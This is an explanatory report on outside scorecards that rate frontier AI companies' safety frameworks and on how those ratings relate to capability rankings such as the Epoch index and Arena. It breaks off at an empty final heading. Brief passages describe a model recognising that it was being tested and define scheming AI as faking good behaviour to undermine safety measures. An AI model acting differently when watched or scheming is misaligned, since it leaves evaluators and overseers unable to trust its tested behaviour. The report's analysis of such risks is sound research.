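# External ratings of frontier AI developers' safety practices and how they relate to capability rank

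## What safety ratings grade and what capability rank means

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, several outside groups have published scorecards that give each company a grade or a percentage for how it manages the risks of its strongest models. The best known are the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which a panel of experts grades companies from A to F, and the research nonprofit SaferAI's ratings of companies' published safety policies.

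People use these grades to judge whether the companies with the most capable models are also the most careful. This matters because the first model able to guide a novice through building a biological weapon will exist inside one company before it exists anywhere else. If the most capable companies are also the most careful, careful companies will have the most dangerous early systems. If care slows a company down, those systems are more likely to come from a company that skipped the checks. Ratings are the usual evidence for either view. Optimists point to the companies near the top of both the safety and capability tables, while pessimists point to how low even the best safety grades are. Both arguments assume that safety ratings measure carefulness and that capability rankings measure capability, and there are reasons to doubt each assumption.

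### Commitments, practices, outcomes and caution

A safety rating might measure a company's commitments, practices, outcomes or caution. Commitments are what the company promises. Practices are what it does, such as the tests it runs and the safeguards it applies. Outcomes are what its models do once people use them. Caution is what it gives up, in money, time or competitive position, to lower risk.

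Hollin AI, an invented company, earns top marks on commitments because it has a ninety-page safety policy, pledges to pause if a model proves too dangerous, and answers every questionnaire promptly. Last spring, after a rival announced a stronger model, Hollin launched its own three weeks early with the biology tests half finished. Its practices are worse than its paperwork, and it has almost no caution, because it put launching ahead of finishing the tests. Its outcomes might still look fine, since it has few users and none of them has tried anything terrible so far.

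For its index, the Future of Life Institute grades each company in six areas, which it calls domains. One covers assessments that companies have carried out rather than promised, and another covers demonstrated safety outcomes. No domain covers what a company gave up. The institute also reports that public reassurance and commercial conduct differ at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, which makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

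The idea of defining caution by what a developer gives up for it comes from the study of signals between states. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied it to AI in an October 2023 brief on costly signals, which are statements or actions that carry a penalty for the sender if it backs down. A public promise ties the sender's hands. It takes little to make, but breaking it later may bring embarrassment or worse. Spending on test facilities is a sunk cost, which the sender bears from the start whatever happens next. On this account, a pause pledge is only as informative as the penalty for breaking it is large. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easy or hard it is to send a signal without performing the action behind it. A policy document is easy to fake in this sense. A cancelled launch is much harder to fake, but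 an outsider still has to guess what would have happened otherwise, because a company that holds a model back may be worried about it or may lack the chips to serve it.

### From the 2023 exercise to the Seoul commitments

An early scorecard shows how easy it is to confuse the four. On 27 October 2023, shortly before the first international AI Safety Summit, the UK government published a list of 42 best practices for frontier AI safety, and six companies released their safety policies the same day at its request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a group of 15 academics, regulation experts and technical researchers, scored the policies against the list. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge published their rapid review. A policy earned two points for each practice it met, one for each it might have met and none for the rest, for a maximum of 84. At least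 two people independently assigned or checked every score. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75% each, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

The group scored only what the companies had written. Anthropic lost most of its missing points on controls over training data, apparently because it thought the government was asking only about data from users. Its score would have been the same whether it had audited its training data thoroughly or not at all. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI lost points mainly because they had not yet published a policy on how safeguards would grow with capability (Microsoft pointed to OpenAI's unfinished one). Meta did badly on preventing misuse and on securing model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. It releases its weights for anyone to download, so its low score there partly reflects a dispute about open release. All six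 companies met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, which made Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspect that the government had worded it too loosely. Readers could change the scores in the group's open spreadsheet. The exercise was a reasonable measure of commitments and disclosure, but it could provide little evidence about practices and almost none about caution.

The review's most pressing request was for the missing policies, and governments soon asked for the same thing. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them, including Amazon, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit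 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each would define thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and, in the extreme, would undertake "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below them. The commitments are voluntary, and they allow a company's approach to "evolve in the future" as long as the company publicly explains the change, so companies could either strengthen or weaken their approach.

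Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, counted twelve with published frameworks in December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of the other eight as having published nothing, including Mistral and Zhipu, and two, IBM and Samsung, as having published a different kind of document. Zhipu, now Z.ai, still had no published framework in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The signatories therefore differed even on the least demanding of the Seoul promises, which was to publish a document.

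### Frameworks, system cards and dangerous-capability evaluations

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its models. Most frameworks work as a series of if-then rules. The company names a dangerous capability and tests its models for it during training and before release. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, one such capability is significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model comes close to having the capability, the framework requires stronger protection of the weights against theft and stronger safeguards on use, and the company must stop if these are not ready.

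That last link is the weakest, since METR found measures against misuse in all twelve frameworks but conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Whether a rule ever takes effect also depends on details that differ between companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes differences in how they define thresholds, how often they test and how much margin they leave between a test result and the threshold. In the worst case, some would delete a model's weights, while others would only pause development.

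Frameworks also change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's since September 2023, five of them from 2026, so a grade for a framework can describe a version the company has already replaced. Having a framework also reveals less about a company once the law requires one, as California's Senate Bill 53 does by making large frontier developers write, publish and comply with a framework. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice.

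Evidence about safety practices comes largely from system cards, or model cards, which developers release with a model to report its tests, limits and safeguards. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page card for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company withheld from the public because of the model's strong hacking abilities. But developers write these cards themselves, and outside graders can seldom check them. Surveys have the same weakness. The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded some frameworks as "substantially implemented" based on the companies' own answers.

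The most closely watched part of a system card is its dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help cause severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one way to test for biological weapons risk. Testers ask novices to work through a simulation of the core steps of an attack, with and without access to the model, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. A badly prompted model can look harmless, so the result depends on how well testers get the model to show its full ability, which is known as elicitation. Only seven of the twelve frameworks that METR read include a stated intention to do this.

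A newer problem with tests of a model's behaviour is that the model may recognise them. Fortune (2025), citing the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, reported that the model often recognised when it was being tested. During a test for political flattery, it said so and asked the evaluators to be honest about their intentions. When a model knows it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. A company can therefore run every evaluation in its framework, report them all truthfully, and still leave a grader unsure how safe the model is.

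### Two measures of capability

Capability rank is a developer's place when companies are ordered by the measured ability of their best model. The two common measures are the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), and Arena, a leaderboard based on user preferences.

The research group Epoch AI built its index to get round a practical nuisance. Benchmarks wear out within months as models approach full marks, and two models often have no benchmark in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on a single scale with one equation:

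expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. With a slope of 2, a model half a unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score about 73%, and one half a unit below it about 27%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that share no benchmark can be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them.

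The published index drew on 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, and is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, and a ranking does not show how small they can be at the top. In late 2025, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another on the paper's original scale, while the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year. First and tenth place were therefore a little over four months of progress apart.

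Ho and colleagues concede that a single number also hides differences in what models do well. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Developers can also train towards popular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models (those anyone can download) do this more aggressively, in which case the index overstates those models' capabilities. Google DeepMind, one of the companies the index ranks, paid for the original paper and employs two of its five authors, though Epoch AI owns and runs the index independently.

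Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that hiding the names until after the vote prevents visitors from favouring a model for its reputation. Arena converts the votes into scores with a statistical method similar to chess ratings, so beating a strong model counts for more than beating a weak one.

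People vote for answers they like. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a paper sceptical of AI generally, makes the narrower and fair point that these votes capture how persuasive an answer is to a typical user with a typical question, and hardly reflect performance on long, consequential tasks. The severe risks lie in those tasks. Companies can also game the leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models. Scores depend partly on luck, so the best of 27 will tend to overstate how good that model is. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30%. In its experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% lifted the model's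 win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the figures are specific and it is fairly clear how private testing and extra data could raise a company's scores.

Arena still lets companies test several anonymous variants. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a pre-release score stays preliminary until enough new votes come in. That should remove much of the luck, but a company can still choose the variant that best suits Arena's voters. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site supports itself by selling evaluations, including to AI labs.

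Arena has a more basic limitation as a guide to who holds the most dangerous systems, because it lists only models that the public can use or soon will be able to. That excludes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld because of its capabilities. The Epoch index can in principle include such a model if four benchmark results exist for it, but a general score may still miss the ability that makes the model dangerous. Epoch AI keeps a separate index for cyber capability, built partly on benchmarks that the general index leaves out.

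### Comparing the two orderings

Analysts compare a safety ranking with a capability ranking using a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. A value near 0 means that a company's place on one list doesn't help predict its place on the other. The usual version, Spearman's, squares the gap between each company's two places and adds up the squares, so one large disagreement counts more than several small ones.

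The correlation between the two rankings is fragile when there are few companies. Suppose five developers are in the same order on both lists, so the correlation is 1. If the company at the top of the safety list drops to the bottom and the other four each move up a place, the correlation falls to exactly 0, even though those four are still in the same order relative to one another. Scorecards don't cover many more companies than that. The Future of Life Institute graded nine in July 2026, and it chose them partly from Arena's leaderboard of 11 April, so most developers with weak models were left out.

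## SaferAI's ratings of published safety frameworks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates companies on how their safety frameworks describe the management of severe risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (December 2025, revised March 2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues applied this method to the twelve companies that had kept their Seoul promise to publish a framework. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The researchers left out system cards, research papers and survey answers, so each score depends only on the company's own framework.

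### From framework text to score

The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria from an earlier SaferAI proposal, which adapted risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking to frontier AI. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total score. Risk identification covers how a company finds risks, including ones nobody has listed yet, and how it traces the steps from a model's abilities to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which test results would show that the risk is near that limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards, such as security for model weights and filters against misuse. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits them.

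Each criterion gets a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0, one that barely mentions it gets 10%, and one that covers it in reasonable detail but with important gaps gets 50%. The steps are smaller at the ends because the researchers think it takes more precision to distinguish no mention from a minimal one than to distinguish frameworks in the middle. "We will" earns more than "we may consider" because a company can't be held to an action it only said it might consider.

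One researcher assigned the initial marks for three of the dimensions, and another assigned those for governance. Two more researchers then checked all the marks for consistency between companies. The paper gives supporting quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 marks (12 companies on 65 criteria).

Risk tolerance is the most risk a company is willing to accept. In the paper's glossary, an ideal tolerance is a less than 1% chance of more than $500 million in economic damage in a year. People could argue about whether that limit was too high and point to it later if the company exceeded it.

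OpenAI's framework comes some way towards this. Under it, a harm is severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic cost runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Three equally weighted criteria apply to the tolerance itself:

- For a tolerance expressed at least in words, OpenAI got 50%.
- For a tolerance that attaches probabilities to the bad outcomes, it got 10%, because it gave the size of the harm but no probability that it would accept.
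- For a tolerance with both severity and probability in numbers, it got 0.

The average is 20%, which makes up four fifths of the risk tolerance score. The other fifth depends on how the company arrived at its tolerance, for example by consulting the public or regulators, and OpenAI got 0 for that. So:

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 0% = 16%

Risk tolerance makes up 35% of its dimension, which makes up 25% of the total, so OpenAI's 16% for risk tolerance contributes 1.4 points to its final score of 33. Full marks would have added about seven more points. Only Meta scored higher on risk tolerance. It got 22% because it described the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area of risk. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it and got about 4%.

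A company's commitment to pause development has little effect on its total score. The criterion closest to measuring caution is whether a company has a policy of halting development until safeguards are good enough. It is worth 20% of 65% of a quarter, or 3.25% of the total, so a company with a perfect pause commitment and a company with none would be 3.25 points apart if their frameworks were otherwise equally good. Security measures for model weights count for more, at about 4.4%.

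The highest score for a pause commitment in the paper's main text was 50%, which four companies received. All four commitments had gaps or qualifications. OpenAI would halt development at its highest capability threshold but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. Anthropic promised to pause training but used weaker language about deployment. Meta would stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so it might not have to stop if a rival's model were equally dangerous. xAI said that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system.

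Other clauses tie a company's standards to its competitors'. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had a similarly dangerous model without them, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Some researchers fear that such clauses let standards fall across the industry, as each company cites another's to justify lowering its own. The paper also reports the Frontier Model Forum's concern that fixed thresholds put a careful company at a disadvantage while less careful ones continue. Whether these clauses are reasonable depends on how much a company reduces the danger by stopping alone, and scoring a policy's wording can't determine that.

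### The twelve scores

Stelling and colleagues gave the following scores, in percent. The overall score is the average of the four dimensions.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 49 | 41 | 26 | 21 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 35 | 38 | 32 | 28 |
| G42 | 24 | 38 | 24 | 17 | 18 |
| Meta | 21 | 15 | 20 | 23 | 27 |
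| Google DeepMind | 20 | 12 | 27 | 22 | 21 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 25 | 28 | 7 | 13 |
| Amazon | 18 | 21 | 23 | 11 | 16 |
| xAI | 16 | 16 | 5 | 22 | 21 |
| NVIDIA | 16 | 23 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| Magic | 11 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Naver | 10 | 18 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Cohere | 8 | 7 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Median | 18 | 20 | 21 | 16 | 17 |
| Best provisions combined | 54 | 75 | 54 | 47 | 39 |

Anthropic's score of 34% shows how much of an ideal its framework describes. The researchers deliberately chose an ideal that no AI company meets, drawn from industries with decades of practice. The score does not mean that Anthropic failed, or that it has dealt with a third of the risk.

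The last row is a more realistic target. It combines the highest mark any company earned on each criterion, which is what a company would score if it copied its competitors' best provisions. This figure is 54% in the paper's abstract and main results but 51% in its discussion and conclusion. The difference comes from the risk analysis and evaluation dimension, where combining the best marks gives 39% but the discussion uses OpenAI's own score of 28%. The 54% figure fits the paper's definition.

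The gap between the median and the best available provisions is widest in governance, at 55 points, and seven of the twelve companies got 0 for internal audit. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow a good deal from banks and nuclear operators, which have long had risk officers, board committees and internal auditors. Risk analysis may be harder to improve, because there may not yet be a reliable way to estimate the chance that a model helps cause a catastrophe. This distinction seems fair, and it makes the weak governance scores harder to excuse.

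Some provisions were missing from almost every framework. No company scored above 10% for having a process to discover kinds of risk it had not already listed. An early version of OpenAI's framework had done better because it included a dedicated team effort to find new categories of risk. All twelve companies scored 0 on whether they promised not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. The median score was 6% for measures against loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' wishes. For these measures, most companies described research they hoped to do.

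Some of the best provisions came from companies without the best models. Companies outside what the paper calls the "frontier five" (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) received the highest mark on 24 of the 65 criteria. Amazon scored highest on security for model weights, with a description of nearly three pages that includes the encryption standards it uses. Naver, a South Korean company, promised to repeat its evaluations every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Cohere, which ranked last overall, had the clearest process for deciding which risks to deal with first.

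Stelling and colleagues offer two explanations. Frontier developers may have something to learn from smaller ones, or ambitious promises may be easier to publish when a company is under less pressure to carry them out. A company whose models are too weak to help with a biological weapon can promise to stop at that threshold without expecting to reach it soon. The same promise is a greater constraint on a company that expects its next model to cross the threshold, yet both companies get equal credit in the ratings.

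### How the weights affect the order

Nobody has shown that the four dimensions matter equally, and giving each a quarter of the total is a choice. The published scores are enough to test it. Suppose risk treatment should count twice as much as each of the others, so that the weights are 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. Google DeepMind's total is then:

0.2 × 22 + 0.2 × 21 + 0.4 × 27 + 0.2 × 12 = 21.8

Meta's is 21.0, so Google moves ahead. Doubling each dimension in turn gives these totals for the top five:

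| Company | Equal weights | Identification doubled | Analysis doubled | Treatment doubled | Governance doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.3 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 35.6 | 37.2 |
| OpenAI | 33.3 | 33.0 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 33.6 |
| G42 | 24.3 | 22.8 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 27.0 |
| Meta | 21.3 | 21.6 | 22.4 | 21.0 | 20.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 20.5 | 20.8 | 20.6 | 21.8 | 18.8 |

OpenAI ranks first if either identification or analysis counts double. Rounding in the published scores could reverse some of the gaps between the top two, which is another reason to treat them as tied. Their lead over everyone else is much more robust. It is smallest when governance counts double, where OpenAI is still 6.6 points ahead of G42.

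Anthropic's lead comes mostly from governance, where it scores 14 points higher than OpenAI. Excluding governance scores, OpenAI would lead 32.7 to 29.3. Anthropic was the only company with a clear equivalent of an executive risk officer or a clear oversight body outside its board (the Long-Term Benefit Trust). It also promised staff protection from retaliation and an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. These arrangements could matter a great deal in a dispute over a launch, but the company can set them up without delaying a launch.

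Changing a single mark can also close most of the gap at the top. OpenAI's pause commitment gets 50% in the paper's main text but 25% in its full table of marks. That one-step difference is worth 3.25 points in risk analysis and 0.8 points overall, and Anthropic's overall lead is only one point. The full table's totals also differ slightly from the main results. It lists Anthropic at 35%, for example. The paper seems to combine more than one round of scoring. This has little effect on the broad picture, but differences of one or two points are too small to read much into.

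### SaferAI's part in G42's framework

G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, came third, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in footnotes, including one on the overall results.

This is a real conflict of interest, although it doesn't necessarily mean anyone marked G42 generously. An organisation that helps write a framework will naturally suggest the provisions it considers important, and it looks for those same provisions when grading. G42 got 90% for a management committee on AI risk, which no other company clearly had, and 90% for promising annual external audits. Readers can check the quotations behind both marks, and an independent grader might well have given the same ones.

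The conflict matters more for interpreting a high score. If governance were excluded, G42 would fall from third place to fifth, with 19.7 against 23.3 for both Meta and Google DeepMind. Provisions for committees and audits are among the easier things for an outside adviser to supply, though they may also be worth having. A company can evidently get a good score partly by taking advice on what to write, which costs far less than holding back a product.

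### The limits of scoring documents

Stelling and colleagues concede that a framework may not match what a company does. Some companies may take precautions they don't publish, and others may break promises they have published, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the promised model card. For example, version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils with a role in safety decisions. Version 3.0 replaced the names with "appropriate governance function", and the company lost marks for governance. Its score would be the same whether the councils continued as before or lost their role.

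The criteria also test whether a provision exists but do little to test its quality. A company can define a clear capability threshold but set it too high to catch a dangerous model in time, or promise an external audit but hire an auditor with little expertise or independence. Anthropic got 75% for external audits even though its framework limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", which means an auditor would not have to check whether the company's procedures worked.

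Finally, the marks require judgment. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%, especially when the company's terms don't match SaferAI's. The researchers discussed the marks until few disagreements remained and published their reasoning so that readers could reach different conclusions. This reasoning tells readers more than a letter grade would.

SaferAI answers the larger objection, that a published framework doesn't show what a company actually does, by saying that it chose criteria covering things a company ought to make public. If a framework doesn't specify who can stop a launch, outsiders can't hold the company to an answer, however good its private arrangements are. A low score therefore means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. Laws have also started to rely on these documents. Companies that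 sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must supply a framework that meets set criteria. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

This is a good defence of the ratings as a measure of accountability. It is weaker if the aim is to find the most careful company, because companies have incentives both to strengthen and to weaken their published commitments. Stelling and colleagues accept that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputation. Fines for broken promises may have the opposite effect, since they give a company a reason to change "will" to "may". Its score would then fall even if it kept running the same tests.

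### Changes in the ratings since 2024

SaferAI published its first ratings on 2 October 2024, and Chow (2024) reported in TIME that xAI had come last. The maximum score was then 5. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's own account of the method, describes a score above 4 as strong and says every company was far below that level.

That edition drew on all of the companies' public documents, including system cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for later narrowing the scope. First, a framework is a formal promise about the future, while a system card may describe something the company did only once. Anthropic, for example, had described open-ended testing for unknown risks in a 2022 research paper, but it received no credit for this under the new rules because the researchers couldn't tell whether the practice had continued. Second, companies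 publish very different amounts, which could favour the larger ones. Third, system cards vary in detail even between models from the same company.

Rating only published frameworks makes the comparison fairer but the ratings less informative about developers' practices. After the first edition, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's scores fell, and OpenAI took second place from Google. Stelling and colleagues attribute Google's ranking below Meta to Meta's more explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring models after release, and to Google's looser wording. AI Lab Watch, which assesses more than frameworks, rated Google well above Meta.

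The criteria have also changed, even though Stelling and colleagues describe a fixed method that lets readers track companies over time. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a scoring sheet from July, uses the same numbering and weights for risk tolerance as their later paper. But the sheet's criterion is whether a company has defined a tolerance for "most" risks, while the paper's criterion covers all of them. xAI scored 57% for risk tolerance on the July sheet and 13% in the paper.

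Part of that fall may come from changes to the framework, since xAI replaced its February 2025 draft with a final version in August. But the paper lists the marks xAI lost because of that revision, and risk tolerance isn't among them. The paper also faults xAI for setting no risk tolerance for loss of control, a gap that would matter less under the older wording. So at least some of the 44 points probably reflect a stricter test. xAI scored 5% on Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a companion sheet, against 22% in the paper. Nearly all of the 5% came from its list of known risks. The later paper gave it credit for setting out five concrete steps someone might take to make a biological or chemical weapon with AI.

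SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute used some of the same criteria to assess companies' frameworks in 2025, so any agreement between them about a framework is weaker evidence than two independent judgments would be.

In other places the companies' own revisions lowered their scores. xAI promised outside testing of its safeguards in its February draft but dropped this in the August version. It also replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases with "we may notify". Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0. It replaced a threshold that gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example with one that referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Version 3.0 also allowed the company to weigh the extra risk from its model against the risk from competitors' models when deciding on a release. Stelling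 and colleagues note that companies sometimes have good reasons to revise a commitment. But neither company published a clear justification, so outsiders could not easily tell whether it had learned something or simply wanted more freedom.

The largest revision came too late for the paper. Anthropic released version 3.0 of its framework on 24 February 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2, which included a promise to pause on its own. Version 3.0 removed that promise. As a rough estimate based on the weights, if Anthropic's mark for its pause commitment fell from 50% to 0 and nothing else changed, its score would drop 1.6 points to 32.6%, just behind OpenAI. Improvements elsewhere in the new version could easily make up the difference.

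The Future of Life Institute graded the newer frameworks in July 2026, as one domain of its index. Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The order of the five companies is nearly the same as in SaferAI's ratings, although the letter grades can't be converted into SaferAI's percentages. Only Google and Meta change places, and they also do so if risk treatment counts double in SaferAI's ratings. In its full report, the institute describes the updated frameworks as fuller than before but with "weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority over decisions. It credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and commitments to outside audits. Anthropic had the highest framework grade of the nine companies, although it had given up its promise to pause alone five months earlier.

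## AI Lab Watch and the disagreements among scorecards

When SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute grade developers' safety frameworks by the same criteria, they rank the developers in nearly the same order. The order differs on scorecards that measure other things, and Google DeepMind and Meta change position the most.

### What AI Lab Watch counted

Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch (2025), a website that listed actions AI companies could take to lower the risk of catastrophe, along with public information on what each company was doing. He grouped the actions into seven weighted categories. The scores on 13 July 2025 were as follows, in percent.

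| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27 | 44 | 29 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Boosting safety research | 14 | 68 | 56 | 37 | 28 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Misuse prevention | 12 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
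| Sharing information on risks | 8 | 35 | 13 | 32 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Planning | 6 | 14 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | 100 | 27 | 21 | 17 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

A scheming AI fakes good behaviour and undermines safety measures to gain power. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to prepare for scheming, especially in models they use internally, and to be ready to catch some schemers if they can't reliably prevent it. Extreme security means being able to protect model weights and code from the world's most capable hacking organisations by the time AI greatly speeds up research.

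In the research category, a company earns credit for publishing extreme-risk research that its competitors can use, and for mentoring outside researchers and giving them deep access to its models.

A third of the total weight went to scheming and extreme security, where no company scored above 8%. This lowered every total, and the differences between companies came mostly from the other categories. Risk assessment and research supplied about 21 of Anthropic's 27 points and 16 of Google DeepMind's 21. Nearly all of Meta's 5 points came from research.

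The weights reflect both how much a category matters for safety and how much the available evidence reveals about it. Outsiders can see very little of a company's security, so although extreme security has less than half the weight of risk assessment, Stein-Perlman may not have thought it less than half as important.

On the site, Stein-Perlman wrote, "I endorse the words more than the numbers," and called the scores and weights largely judgment calls. He had been equally frank in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced the redesigned site. One reader asked why the site then used so many numbers. Another thought it silly to put percentages on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Stein-Perlman answered that the numbers were much better than nothing and conveyed real information. One of the site's designers added that they helped readers see where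 companies differed most.

These are decent reasons to use the numbers as a guide to the notes underneath, but not to compare them with another scorecard's. Anthropic's 27% is a share of a list that one person drew up, so comparing it with SaferAI's 34% can't show that Anthropic's documents are better than its conduct.

Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its scores do not reflect the framework revisions and model releases of 2026. A few category scores had changed by September, none by more than five points. If the weights and the two smallest categories stayed as they were in July, Anthropic finished on about 28%, Google DeepMind on 20% and OpenAI on 18%.

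### The Foundation Model Transparency Index and the Berkeley assessment

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is narrower and measures how much companies disclose. It gives each of 13 companies a score out of 100, based on indicators that range from how a model is built to its effects on society. To earn a point, a company has to disclose something specific, such as its five largest sources of a given kind of training data or the energy it used. Only a small part of the index covers tests for dangerous capabilities.

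IBM came first with 95, the highest score in the index's three editions, and disclosed six things that no other company did. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14, and the average was about 41. IBM's result can't be assumed to hold on other scorecards. The company had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, and it doesn't appear in SaferAI's ratings.

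Wan and colleagues also found that scores depended on how much effort companies put into reporting. They asked companies to submit their own transparency reports and gathered the information themselves for six that didn't, including Anthropic and xAI. Companies that prepared a report and discussed it with the researchers scored considerably higher. Some of that gap may reflect greater openness, but some must come from having staff who know what the researchers are looking for.

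Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the table. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Anthropic disclosed everything that OpenAI did except a reward scheme for reporting flaws in AI systems and a policy on keeping and deleting data. It also disclosed information that OpenAI did not.

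The average had been 58 in 2024. Meta lost 29 points in a year, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. The researchers had changed many of the indicators, so part of the fall probably reflects harder questions. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, which came third, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies usually reported testing their models for risks, but often gave too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model can do well on questions it has already seen, so any scorecard that relies on system cards may give credit for results that mean less than they appear to.

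In April 2026, the University of California, Berkeley published a risk-management assessment comparing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta with a set of high-priority practices for general-purpose AI, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). It found "varying levels of alignment" and called for better documentation and controls, including in risk assessment and in managing models after release. eWeek does not report a ranking of the four companies.

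### How closely the orders agree

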